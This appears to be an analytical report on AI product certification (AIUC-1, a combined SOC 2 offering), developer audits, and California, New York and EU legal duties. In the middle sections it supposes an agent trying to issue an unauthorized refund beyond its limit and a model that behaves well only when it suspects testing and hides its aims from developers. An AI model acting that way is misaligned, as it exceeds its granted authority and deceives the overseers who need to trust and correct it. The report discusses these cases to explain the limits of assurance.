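In July 2026 AIUC described its certification model to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, accredited outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026), the audit firm where Sigman works, announced in February that it was the first accredited auditor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same audit of operational controls. BSI is a standards and certification body, not an accounting firm, so a product can be certified without an accountant's opinion.

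AIUC helps a client prepare, tests the result and then decides whether to issue the certificate. This combination of roles is a weakness, and it would threaten an accountant's independence. The outside auditor checks the controls, but AIUC runs the technical tests, which are the most informative part for anyone interested in behaviour. As an insurer, AIUC may have a reason to be strict, because it would not want to insure products that fail, but it also earns money when more companies seek certificates.

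AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the board and warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". If most companies used the same tests and those tests missed a kind of attack, all the certified products could be vulnerable to it at once. AIUC also told the board that certification should not be equated with assurance about a particular deployment, and that neither guarantees safety.

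### Why AIUC-1 does not reach alignment

AIUC-1 applies to identified products in use. AIUC advises financial institutions to include the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and points of human approval when they define the system to assess. It argues that assessing the underlying model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled".

An assessment that finds a product well controlled cannot establish that its underlying model is aligned. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to $100. Under AIUC-1, the shop would show how its software restricts the agent's tools, enforces the limit and records each action. A tester would then try to get the agent to exceed its authority.

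If the agent asks for a $5,000 refund and the software blocks it, the shop's controls have protected both the shop and the customer, and the product might well deserve its certificate. But the model still attempted something it was not supposed to do, and it could cause real harm in a product with looser limits. The certificate does not distinguish this model from one that never made the attempt, because both would pass.

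A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would be even harder to detect. The standard's tests could expose some forms of dishonesty, such as invented facts, but studying whether a model hides its aims from its developers requires methods aimed at the model itself. Developers report some of that work in system cards.

The standard's coverage of dangerous capabilities is also limited. Its "society" area covers guardrails that stop people from using a product for hacking or other serious harm. An assessor can find that these guardrails resist a set of attacks without measuring what the model could do if someone removed them. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds concern what the model can do, so an AIUC-1 certificate for a customer-service agent built on Claude would neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's conclusion about those thresholds.

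A developer could still seek certification for an agent that it sells. KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the holders, which sell products and are not among the large providers compared here. If OpenAI had an agent certified, a buyer would learn something useful about it, but should check which model version AIUC tested. AIUC lists a change in the underlying model among the events that should lead a financial institution to reassess a system.

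### The AICPA's combined offering

The AICPA is now bringing the two kinds of work together. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes its joint offering with AIUC, which combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. Bramwell reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering was still in pilot in autumn 2026, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

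Combining SOC 2 work with AIUC-1 tests makes sense for a company that sells an agent. The SOC 2 work can show whether the company protected customers' data and controlled changes to its software over a period, and the tests can show how the agent responded to attacks. Otherwise, a buyer would have to obtain and compare two sets of documents that might cover different products and dates.

The partners' description, "business risk", also indicates the limits fairly well. It covers an agent that gives a customer false information or deletes a company's files. It fits much less well with the risk that a new model could help develop a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on people who have no contract with the seller.

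Buyers who receive one of the first combined reports should find out whether the accountant's opinion covers the technical tests or only the controls around them. If AIUC ran the tests and the opinion covers only the controls, buyers should not treat the test results as backed by the accountant. They should also compare the system boundary in the SOC 2 report with the agent on the certificate.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

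A separate programme targets AI developers directly. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September.

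The reference to internal controls is the best clue to what these auditors will examine, and it suggests their work will be closer to a SOC examination than to METR's tests of models. An auditor might check whether a company tested a model before release, reported incidents to its managers and gave its safety team the authority to delay a launch. A standard SOC 2 report does not have to cover any of these points.

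In AI, "auditor" can mean an accounting firm, a security company or a group of researchers who test models, and each would produce a different kind of evidence. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, but an accountant needs suitable criteria before giving an opinion. In early 2027, the companies may therefore announce their auditors well before there are any findings.

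How useful the audits are to outsiders will depend on which systems they cover and who may read the results. An audit of research systems with a public summary would fill a gap that SOC reports leave, while a confidential report on company policies would add much less for customers and the public.

### Legal duties in California, New York and the European Union

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has made some of what developers publish mandatory. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and states how much outside evaluators were involved. Anthropic wrote its Frontier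 Compliance Framework for this law and applies it alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The act does not require an outside audit, so a developer can comply by reporting its own tests. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. This gives a system card more weight than ordinary marketing. The ban is still a weaker check than an audit, because nobody has to examine the evidence before publication, and a sincere but mistaken judgment may not break the law.

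New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act similarly requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not yet apply in December 2026.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed.

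The code expects signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched properly and found no suitable evaluators. The evaluators do not give an accountant's opinion on the developer's claims. The developer sends its full report on the model to the EU's AI Office, and has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.
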